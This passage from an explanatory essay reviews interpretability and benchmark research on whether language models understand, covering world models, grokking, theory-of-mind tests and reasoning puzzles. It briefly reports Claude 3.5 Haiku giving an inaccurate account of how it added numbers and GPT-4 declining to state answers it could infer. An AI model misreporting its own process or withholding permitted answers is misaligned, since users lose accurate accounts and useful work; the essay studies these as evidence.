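Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from recovering the real street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-route network and found an accurate map. They could reliably read the taxi's position from the activations at 99.6% of intersections. They also took taxis one move from their destination and changed the network's representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection, also one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the right move for the new position, compared with 8% when the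 change was random.

They attribute the impossible streets to the network sometimes losing track of which intersection it is at. It has to store 4,516 intersections in overlapping directions. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which was rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's signal can overpower it. The network then makes a move that would be legal somewhere else. Vafa and colleagues had shown that random errors at the same rate would not ruin a map, but these errors cluster in unfamiliar conditions rather than occurring at random.

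Beckmann and colleagues tested this by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose from 63% to only 72%, so either the repair was incomplete or something else also goes wrong.

The network trained on shortest routes had a much poorer map, even though it was excellent at finding the shortest route, the usual test of a navigation system. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of its intersections. This measure is stricter than the earlier probes because it counts every intersection equally, however few rides cross it.

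The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues measured whether a network's routes fit a single map, while Beckmann and colleagues measured whether the network contains such a map. A visitor with a perfect map who keeps losing their place would fail the first test and pass the second. Beckmann and colleagues therefore propose that researchers ask how well a model represents the streets, tracks its position and heads for its destination, rather than whether it has a world model. In one training run they followed, these abilities developed at different times.

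### From a memorised table to a rule

In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carries out a computation. A simple example is the induction head, which completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, one part of the network marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another part finds the mark and makes "Jordan" more likely. The circuit also works for random strings of tokens, for which an n-gram model would have no counts. It is a general procedure, but Beckmann and Queloz don't think it amounts to grasping a principle.

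Their main example of a principle is modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on some of the 12,769 sums in the addition table for a 113-hour clock. The network soon got all of its training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the others rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

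Researchers worked out what the network had learned to do by analysing its weights and switching parts of it off. For 55 + 71, the steps are as follows.

1. The network turns each number into an angle. One hour is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. It combines the two angles, A and B, using the rules

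   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

The results are the cosine and sine of 401.4 degrees. These equal the cosine and sine of 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13, because a full turn of 360 degrees changes neither, so the network never has to subtract 113.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and the angle for that answer. The right answer, 13, scores 1 because the difference is zero.
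4. It repeats this on other circles, where the angles are several times larger, and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because a cosine changes very little near its peak. On the first circle, 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as 13. On a circle where every angle is doubled, 70 also scores 0.998. The network used five circles, but three with made-up speeds are enough to show how the scores separate.

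| Possible answer | Normal angles | Angles × 2 | Angles × 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.10 | 1.9 |
| 70 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

Each wrong answer does well on some circles, but only 13 does well on all of them.

The circuit formed gradually, although from the outside the network seems to go from not understanding to understanding quite suddenly. The researchers switched off the circuit at various points in training and measured how well the network did from memory. They also switched off everything else and measured how well the circuit did alone. These tests showed that the circuit formed while the network was still relying on memorised answers. The score on new sums jumped later, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers that had been getting in the way.

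Partway through training, the network contained both a memorised table and a partly formed rule, and no single step turned one into the other. Someone who holds the binary view would therefore again have to justify a threshold, such as the point where the rule alone gives the right answer to most sums.

The principle is also narrow. The network's training sums all used a clock of size 113, and it has no number for the clock's size that you could change, as you can change one number in EQUATION to find out how far things fall on the Moon. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding crystallised because it formed during training and then stopped developing. They contrast it with fluid understanding, which allows a system to find a new principle when a new problem arises.

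Networks do not all learn the same method for a task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same task. Two networks could therefore give identical answers but reach them differently. That difference matters a great deal to Dr Decode, but not to Dr Benchmark.

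### Did a network trained on orbits learn Newton's law?

A network can also learn a good rule without learning a deeper one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting stars. It accurately predicted the planets' future positions, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Kepler could make such predictions without Newton's law of gravitation, so the researchers wanted to know whether the network had also learned that law, under which the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them.

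The researchers gave the network a small number of correct forces and trained it further to predict the rest. A network that already used Newton's law internally should need only a few examples, as a physicist would, but this one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers looked for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one set of solar systems to another. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

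*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the network's failure to how its data was encoded. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and the network started with no information that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. It had to learn this from examples and learned it only roughly, so it could not reliably work out the distances that Newton's law depends on.

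Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up. The transformer then learned different methods depending on how many past positions it could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, much as Kepler would have done, and with a very short one it computed forces.

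A short history is enough because of how Newtonian motion works. If Δt is a small interval of time, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network that has just two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it does best by learning how the acceleration depends on position.

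This result is good evidence that a transformer can learn a physical law from prediction alone. It is weaker evidence about models that nobody has designed for the purpose, because Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for and removed the easier alternative. The network with a long history also predicted orbits well, so training did not push it to learn about forces. It had learned something general and roughly true about planets, more than a table of positions but less than Newton's law.

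### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned arithmetic from ordinary text. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how it adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

The second path uses what the researchers call a look-up table, because the model has memorised, as most people have, that a 6 and a 9 make a 5 in the last place. The model uses this entry in many different situations. In one case, it was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for a 6 and a 9 became active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. LOOK-UP can retrieve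 an answer only when someone asks for it directly, whereas this model also has to recognise that a citation calls for addition.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, including that it "carried the 1". They found no sign of that method in the model's computation. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text.

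The false explanation shows that the model's correct explanation of a method is poor evidence that it used the method, but it doesn't count against the model's ability to add. Some philosophers treat being able to explain something in one's own words as a sign of understanding. When a person does a sum and then explains it, they usually use the same knowledge for both. This model didn't, so someone assessing it would have to test its addition and its explanations separately.

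### Many mechanisms at once

Claude 3.5 Haiku reached Austin both in two steps and by a shortcut, and added 36 and 59 along two paths. The Othello network had a representation of the board and some simpler rules. Beckmann and Queloz think this is typical, and call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some only reproduce training text, some are rules of thumb, and some embody the connections that Beckmann and Queloz count as understanding. These mechanisms run in parallel and rarely interact, and the output combines their results.

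In a 2025 experiment, Merullo and colleagues partly separated the weights a language model uses for recall from those it uses for reasoning. They distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second group, the model largely stopped reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given.

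A poor mechanism can outweigh a good one, so a model that has what it needs to judge an argument correctly may not always do so. Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit that handled the logical form of an argument correctly. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences were.

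According to Beckmann and Queloz, people, unlike language models, look for a few principles that explain many facts, and can override their rules of thumb. They think this is part of why we trust people who understand a subject. We can't tell from a language model's right answer whether a principle or a lucky mixture of shortcuts produced it.

The warning about trust is sound, but models differ from people less sharply than it seems. Most people also know 6 + 9 by heart and can tell at a glance that 36 + 59 is a bit under 100. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts, and base their argument on what people do when they stop and think. The circuit studies mostly examine how a model produces a single token, which is closer to a person's first reaction than to careful thought. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which they could use to catch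 a bad shortcut. To find out whether they do, researchers have to follow a model over many steps in cases where a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer.

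## What do uneven successes and failures show?

Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Psychologists use stories like this to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave such stories to people and to language models. GPT-4 scored well below the people. It correctly answered that Jill would feel hurt, but usually added that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. LLaMA2-70B, an otherwise weaker model from Meta, did better than the people, scoring perfectly in 14 of its 15 runs.

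The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. With this wording, GPT-4 got every story right. It could apparently work out what Lisa knew, but it would not assert something the story didn't state. The researchers suspect that training it not to make things up had made it too cautious.

They also wrote new stories in three versions: one in which the speaker seemed not to know, one in which she seemed to know, and one with no clue. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers when the speaker seemed to know as when there was no clue. In the original test "she didn't know" was always the right answer, so a model that tended to give that answer regardless of the story would have got full marks.

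GPT-4 was therefore better than LLaMA2-70B at what the psychologists wanted to measure, even though its score was worse. In cognitive scientists' terms, GPT-4 had more competence than its performance suggested, and LLaMA2-70B had less.

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call these two problems being wrong for the wrong reasons and being right for the wrong reasons. In one of their examples, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen, but only because forks are usually kept there.

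Developers can also produce undeserved successes by training a model on the questions it got wrong. Hu and colleagues compare this to adding each failed multiplication to a look-up table, which raises the scores without changing the method. They recommend testing models whose weights are public and fixed, because a company can change a model that people use only through its website.

### The transparent bag

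In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests of false belief. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to the correct continuation, that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the story. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a friend had told her that the bag held popcorn and she believed the friend. It gave "chocolate" 87% even when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself.

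Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average. Suppose a machine solves a hundred multiplication problems such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but can't do 213 × 261. It scores over 99%, but it evidently hasn't learned to multiply. The argument works if only the lack of a general method could explain the failure, but the failure with the transparent bag had other possible explanations.

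People also have trouble with some of these changes. When Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people altered stories of this kind, the participants failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, now say that researchers should measure how people do instead of assuming they get everything right. They add that the models still did significantly worse than people. A model could also fail because an altered story tests other things, such as knowledge of transparent plastic.

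In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find out which step was going wrong. They gave each of 14 stories to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty times. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers then added one piece of information at a time.

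| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is transparent, and anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at the container and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at the container and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

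Explaining that "transparent" meant anyone could see inside the bag made no difference. It should have helped if, as Keller and Eisenmann suggest, the models struggled because they had never seen a transparent bag. GPT-4 had difficulty with a later step, inferring that a person who reads the label would also look at the container and recognise the contents.

Pi and colleagues conclude that the models were doing more than matching patterns, since the extra sentences didn't make the stories any more like the ones the models could already solve. They also conclude the models' theory of mind was less robust than people's, because a reader with a firm grasp of other minds would supply the missing step. The sentence that helped most nearly states what Anna believes, so the result shows where the models went wrong but does less to excuse the error. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with that sentence.

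Ullman's results also show how much a model's answer can depend on wording. When he asked what Sam loves eating, rather than what she believes, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn for the transparent bag. An earlier version of his paper reported the opposite, apparently because of an accidental double space in the story. A model that changes its answer because of a space doesn't have a secure grasp of the story, but this sensitivity also makes a single wording a poor test of any model.

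### Explaining a rhyme scheme and then getting it wrong

GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly. When asked to write in one, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked about those words, it answered that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the term "potemkin", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to Russia.

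Their argument starts from why exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a haiku, but people fall into only a few. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and make the same mistake in every haiku. A teacher therefore needs only a few questions to find the mistake.

To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 to everything it counts as a correct use of the concept and 0 to everything else. Let f\* be the correct interpretation and H the set of all interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S such that

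if f is in H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. But this holds only for interpretations in H. A model might have an interpretation that no person has, one that agrees with f\* on every question in S but is wrong on other questions. Its high score on a law or biology exam would then be much weaker evidence of understanding than a student's.

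Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use each concept they had defined by judging whether something was an example of it, writing an example, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

The models got 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks wrong. They were wrong on a little over a quarter of the questions that asked them to judge examples. The published rate for those questions is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that a score of 1 matches random guessing, which is wrong half the time.

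They also asked models to judge their own examples in a new conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, so it was not just applying a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. But o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, contradicted itself in under 2%.

Another of their tests needed no human graders. After answering a question correctly, a model wrote more questions on the same subject, answered them, and marked its answers. In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Overall, the mark contradicted the model's own answer about 31% of the time.

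Mancoridis and colleagues treat their figure from this test as a minimum for how often models misunderstand, since either the answer or the mark must be mistaken. But careless slips also count as misunderstandings in this test. The models also had to write some slightly wrong answers on purpose, and a model could understand the subject but be bad at that.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the case. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same test. Some of the test looks hard, such as deciding whether posts from the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting" showed a particular psychological bias, a task for which behavioural scientists supplied the right answers. Most teachers have also met a student who can recite a definition but can't use it, so a correct definition may not be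 enough to show understanding in people either.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the last point. In a further analysis, they counted a model as having passed only if it gave the definition and also judged several examples correctly. Models that met this requirement were only modestly more likely to get ten more examples right. Ten out of ten is a strict standard, though, since a student who is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time.

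Despite these doubts, an exam that is a good test for law students may still be a bad one for language models, and only further questions of a different kind can show whether it is. It remains unclear how often models' errors are unlike people's.

### Moving disks

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same rule for choosing the next move works for any number of disks, so adding disks makes the solution longer but requires no new ideas.

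Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to models that write out long reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the tower almost every time with five disks and began to fail at about eight. As each puzzle got harder, every model's score eventually fell to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. When the prompt included a method for solving the tower, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers, most of them at Apple, concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

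*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake by Shojaee and colleagues. In another of their puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river without certain combinations of people being left together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had still marked models as failing when they didn't solve it.

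Lawsen also argued that many models had stopped writing out moves because the list was too long. One had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop listing moves there. When he asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

A long list of moves is also unforgiving. Suppose a solver knows the method perfectly but makes a slip on one move in 200. The chance of getting through the whole puzzle without a mistake is

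0.995^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 86% for five disks, 28% for eight and 0.6% for ten. The solver's score collapses, but their understanding of the puzzle is the same throughout. This may also be why supplying the method didn't help, since people who already know a recipe don't cook any better for having it read to them.

Lawsen's reply doesn't explain everything. He says he ran too few trials for firm statistics, and that most models failed well before they would have run out of space. Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could do it from memory. Random slips don't explain all the results either, because they would cause the first mistake at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake before the fiftieth move with twelve.

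The most telling failure is on the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't solve it, although it could manage 31 moves of the tower. So it didn't fail because the puzzle was impossible or the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the model had probably had less practice with them. This supports the sceptics who think that language models depend heavily on having seen something similar, though the evidence comes from one model on one puzzle.

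### The Riemann hypothesis and the coffee mugs

All of these experiments used models that are now old, and their successors have come far in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites, as one example of recent progress, a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The generalized version includes the original Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

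A new proof avoids several of the problems with ordinary tests. No model could have copied it from its training data, because nobody had written it before. Because Lean checks it, it can't succeed by sounding plausible to a sympathetic reader, as a program can in a Turing test. It is also far too long and exact to be a lucky guess.

It is less clear which system deserves the credit. A model that tries many approaches while a program rejects the bad ones is an embedded system, and any mathematicians who guided it are part of a larger, distributed system. The proof is strong evidence that such a system can work through a very difficult part of mathematics, but it doesn't show how reliable the model would be without the checker.

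Kelly and colleagues at Google instead wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy. One involves looking at a picture of coffee mugs and counting those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another involves naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on the questions, which come in families of four closely related versions. The best five models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a family counted as solved only if a model was right consistently, across repeated tries and all four versions, the same five averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once in four tries and what it got right every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

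These figures don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, and they looked for mistakes that people would find shocking.

The best models solved every family at least once in four tries, which suggests that they mostly have the abilities the questions call for but don't always use them. This isn't quite proof, because a model that guessed among three plausible numbers of mugs would be right at least once in four tries about 80% of the time. But guessing can't explain a score of 96% or more on the first try.

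The mistakes also seem to cluster. Each family has four versions, and a model tries each version four times, giving sixteen answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all sixteen right for only about 61% of the families. The actual average is 86%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in fewer families. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and that letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols.

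### What would explain a record like this?

One reading is that language models understand nothing, and succeed by using memorised material and superficial patterns. If so, they should do worse the further a question is from anything in their training data, and training a model to correct one mistake should do little for similar questions. The transparent bag and the river puzzle fit this reading quite well, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't. A sceptic can say the proof recombined techniques mathematicians already knew. Most proofs by people do too, so the sceptic has to say what else understanding the problem would have required.

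Another reading is that models have a partial understanding of most things, like a student halfway through a course. If so, they should do worse as questions get harder, and hints should help. Hints did help GPT-4, whose score on the transparent containers rose from 20% to 40% and then 90% as the story supplied more of the reasoning. But a student who can prove a famous theorem can normally count the mugs in a picture. One could defend the prediction by saying that counting them is hard *for a language model*. Shojaee and colleagues similarly say that their puzzles can't be ranked by difficulty for models according to how much computation they need. That may be right, but the prediction can be tested only if someone can say which questions are hard for models before seeing which ones they get wrong.

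The third reading is that a model understands some subjects and not others. If so, its mistakes should cluster by subject, and rewording a question should not change its answers in a subject it understands. We would expect the cluster of errors in visual perception if current models understand a good deal of mathematics but less of what is in a picture.

This reading can also be too easy to defend. GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but not write in one, which could be described as understanding the definition but not the practice. If the targets of understanding are narrow enough, the reading will fit any list of successes and failures. It is informative only if the targets are ones people would recognise beforehand, such as rhyme or counting objects in pictures.

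None of these readings explains why a model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, with the same weights both times. Part of the reason is that programs usually pick each token with some randomness. Another part may be the mixture of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe, in which a good method and a poor shortcut compete to produce the answer. The network trained on random taxi routes had an accurate map of Manhattan and still sometimes got its position wrong. People make slips too, and one wrong sum doesn't prove that an accountant doesn't understand addition, though getting one sum in seven wrong would call for an explanation.

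An experiment could distinguish between the readings better than another overall score would. Researchers could take a model that often miscounts the steaming mugs, train it on that question and a few close variants, and then test it on other tasks. If it has only memorised answers, it should improve on those questions but hardly at all on counting parked cars. If it has newly come to understand counting things in pictures, it should also get better at counting cars, birds and chairs, but not at rhyming. If it often failed to use what it already understood, in counting and in other tasks, training it to check its work on the mugs might improve its rhymes as well.

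## Do ELIZA, language models and people belong on one scale?

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) puts ELIZA and today's chatbots in the same category. She grants that a language model is more complex and draws on a huge amount of training text instead of hand-written rules. But she writes that models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are, at a fundamental level, "also only manipulating linguistic form". Readers supply the meaning by asking what the author must have been trying to convey, given what the author knows and expects the reader to know. This requires imagining a mind behind the text, which people do by reflex even when there isn't one.

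This explains why fluent text is so persuasive. But readers do the same with text by people who know what they are talking about, so the explanation doesn't show that language models understand nothing. To show that, Bender needs the claim behind her octopus story, that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. Trott points out in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* that Bender and Koller's version of this claim made an exception for models also trained on images or through social interaction, which might understand partially. Gemini processes images, so by their 2020 standard it might be a candidate for partial understanding.

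The computer scientist Andrew Ng takes the opposite view. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter he wrote soon after the first Othello experiments, he says he had long avoided the question because no scientific test for understanding exists. The Othello network's internal representation of the board persuaded him that language models do understand the world "to some extent". He adds that a model that has learned to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages too, which he finds hard to explain without some understanding. This observation fits the later discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features in English, French and Chinese, but it is better evidence that the model connects the languages with one another than that it understands the world they describe.

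Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, is more confident. He doesn't claim that models have experiences or minds like ours, but he thinks most human understanding doesn't depend on experience. He also doesn't claim that they can do all the thinking people can. He writes that he can't think as Einstein could, but that this doesn't mean he can't think.

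Masley also compares "understand" with "lift". Only people and animals lifted things before there were machines to help, and nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate. The comparison works if understanding is like lifting, which requires only that the crate leave the ground. Other words don't apply to machines so easily. An answering machine can play "Sorry I missed your call", but it isn't sorry. Someone who agrees with Bender will say that "understand" is more like "sorry", so the forklift example illustrates Masley's view but doesn't support it much.

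### A different kind of understanding

In 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleague David Krakauer suggested that AI might have produced new modes of understanding. Language models would be better suited to problems that call for a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people to problems where little is known but strong causes are at work. Keller and Eisenmann report that Mitchell and Krakauer treat human understanding as causal knowledge of concepts, which a model trained on correlations may not be able to get.

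Mitchell was still arguing along these lines in a summer 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* She describes AI as learning and reasoning very differently from humans, and doubts that there is any single notion of real understanding. She mentions a philosopher whose talk divided understanding into 25 types. Her own example is a chatbot that writes a beautiful, coherent short story, then gets questions about it wrong in strange ways. She says such a model understands along one dimension but not another, and that deep understanding might just be understanding along many dimensions.

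Language models may have a more uneven set of abilities than people, and they may also learn and reason differently, but only the second claim supports the view that they differ in kind. Uneven abilities don't make something a different kind of thing. A brilliant translator who can't follow a recipe has an ordinary human mind, and one could record her abilities on several scales that apply to everybody. If models differ from people only in this way, we need more than one scale. If they also learn and reason differently, even equal scores might come from different kinds of understanding.

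Mitchell repeats an old saying in AI that easy things are hard and hard things are easy. For a person, writing a publishable proof is much harder than answering questions about a story they wrote. If the order is reversed for a model, it makes little sense to say that the model has reached the level of a bright teenager or a professor, because those descriptions assume that abilities develop in the human order.

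People still disagree about how different the underlying processes are. In September 2026 the magazine Undark interviewed five experts, including Bender and Mitchell, about whether AI can match human intelligence. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, a commentary on the interviews, Downes (2026) says that most of the five regard the two kinds of intelligence as fundamentally different but don't explain what makes them so. He suspects they don't know, since nobody can say how people attach meaning to words. He thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from what humans and machines are made of.

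Downes is right that claiming a difference between language models and people requires an account of both, and his own claim that they are the same requires one too. Researchers have found out how one language model adds 36 and 59, but nobody has traced a person's addition in comparable detail.

Antipov (2026) reports the interviews at more length in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* ("Is AI intelligent at all?"). In Mitchell's example, a dishwasher has broken down and ChatGPT advises pressing the red button to the left of the door, but there are two red buttons. A person would look at the machine and probably work out which one to press, whereas a model that can write the instructions may not be able to apply them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that there is a single ability called intelligence. She thinks people have various abilities, some of which interfere with each other, such as pursuing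 a goal quickly and exploring for no obvious benefit. A toddler who spends an hour dropping things on the floor is exploring very well but is bad at pursuing a goal quickly.

Gopnik is talking about intelligence, but her point is also a problem for a single scale of understanding. If getting better at one part of understanding can make a system worse at another, there may be no single direction that counts as "more". GPT-4 may be an example. Its developers made it more careful about unsupported claims, and the same caution seems to have stopped it from saying that Lisa didn't know about the curtains.

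### Is it useful to say that a model understands?

When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we assume she wants to catch the bus, and we can predict that she will wave at the driver without knowing anything about her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, applies it to language models in a chapter he first published with three colleagues in 2023. He argues that we can't observe "real" understanding in anyone, human or machine. In his view, we attribute it to people because doing so helps us predict and deal with them, and whether we should attribute it to a model depends on whether it helps there too.

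Describing a language model as if it had mental states often helps people use it. A user who thinks "it has confused the two Johns in my email" will know what to write next, and no description of the model's weights would help as much. Such descriptions are less useful for other machines. Van Dijk notes that physics will help you land a rover on Mars more than theories about what the rover wants.

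ELIZA does badly by this standard. Someone who believed that it understood them would expect "I am not unhappy" to get a different reply from "I am unhappy", but the same rule applies to both. ELIZA's script is only a few pages long and predicts its replies perfectly. There is no such short script for a language model, and the best available way to predict its replies is usually to treat it as something that understands the question.

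The stance can also mislead. A person who says they carried the 1 has normally done so, so we would wrongly expect the same of Claude 3.5 Haiku. And if attributing understanding to a system predicts its behaviour well across thousands of new situations, it is natural to ask what about the system makes the predictions work. Van Dijk doesn't object to looking for an answer, but he holds that whether to attribute understanding doesn't depend on whether it is an actual property of the system. People who hold a model-based account will think he has left out what they were asking about.

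The AI researcher Murray Shanahan recommends more caution about such words. Van Dijk presents Shanahan's argument through an example. When we ask a model to complete "The capital city of the Netherlands is", Shanahan says, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the patterns in its training text. A model can correctly answer "Amsterdam" to that question without knowing any geography. But the experiment on Dallas and Austin showed that a model may predict the next word by combining facts about places, so Shanahan's description of the question doesn't establish how the model arrives at the answer.

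His caution is still sensible as advice about language. He doesn't mind people saying that their phone thinks it is in the car park, since this misleads nobody, but similar language about a program that converses may well mislead people. Masley proposes a test that seems fair to both sides. Using a human word is bad when it implies abilities that the system lacks, and avoiding the word is just as bad when that implies the system lacks abilities it has. For example, someone who hears that a model "doesn't really understand" mathematics may conclude that it will never prove anything new, which is false.

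### What one failure can show

The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes a public debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. The museum asked whether chatbots really understand, or whether the models behind them are just a mass of data and calculations that simulates understanding. The question allows only these two answers.

Keller and Eisenmann think that much of the scepticism about language models rests on the assumption that abilities are all-or-nothing. Critics find a task that people can do and models can't, and infer that models lack the ability altogether. Keller and Eisenmann cite Ullman's altered stories and the Tower of Hanoi experiments as examples. They say that the inference would be valid if the assumption were true, since any significant gap between people and models would then prove that the models had none of the ability. But abilities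 vary among people too, so they reject both the assumption and the inference.

They are right to reject the inference from a failed test to a missing ability, but it is a bad inference even on the binary view. Pregnancy doesn't come in degrees, and a pregnancy test can still come out negative when a woman is pregnant. The inference needs a further premise, that anything with the ability would have passed. That premise may be true of some tests and false of others, whether or not the ability comes in degrees. GPT-4, for example, failed the story about the curtains although it could work out what Lisa knew.

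Rejecting the inference also doesn't establish the degree view. Suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers and gets 80% right. It might have a rough method that is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. Or it might have a good method, right 95% of the time, that it uses on two-thirds of the kinds of question, and guess on the others:

(2/3 × 95%) + (1/3 × 50%) = 80%.

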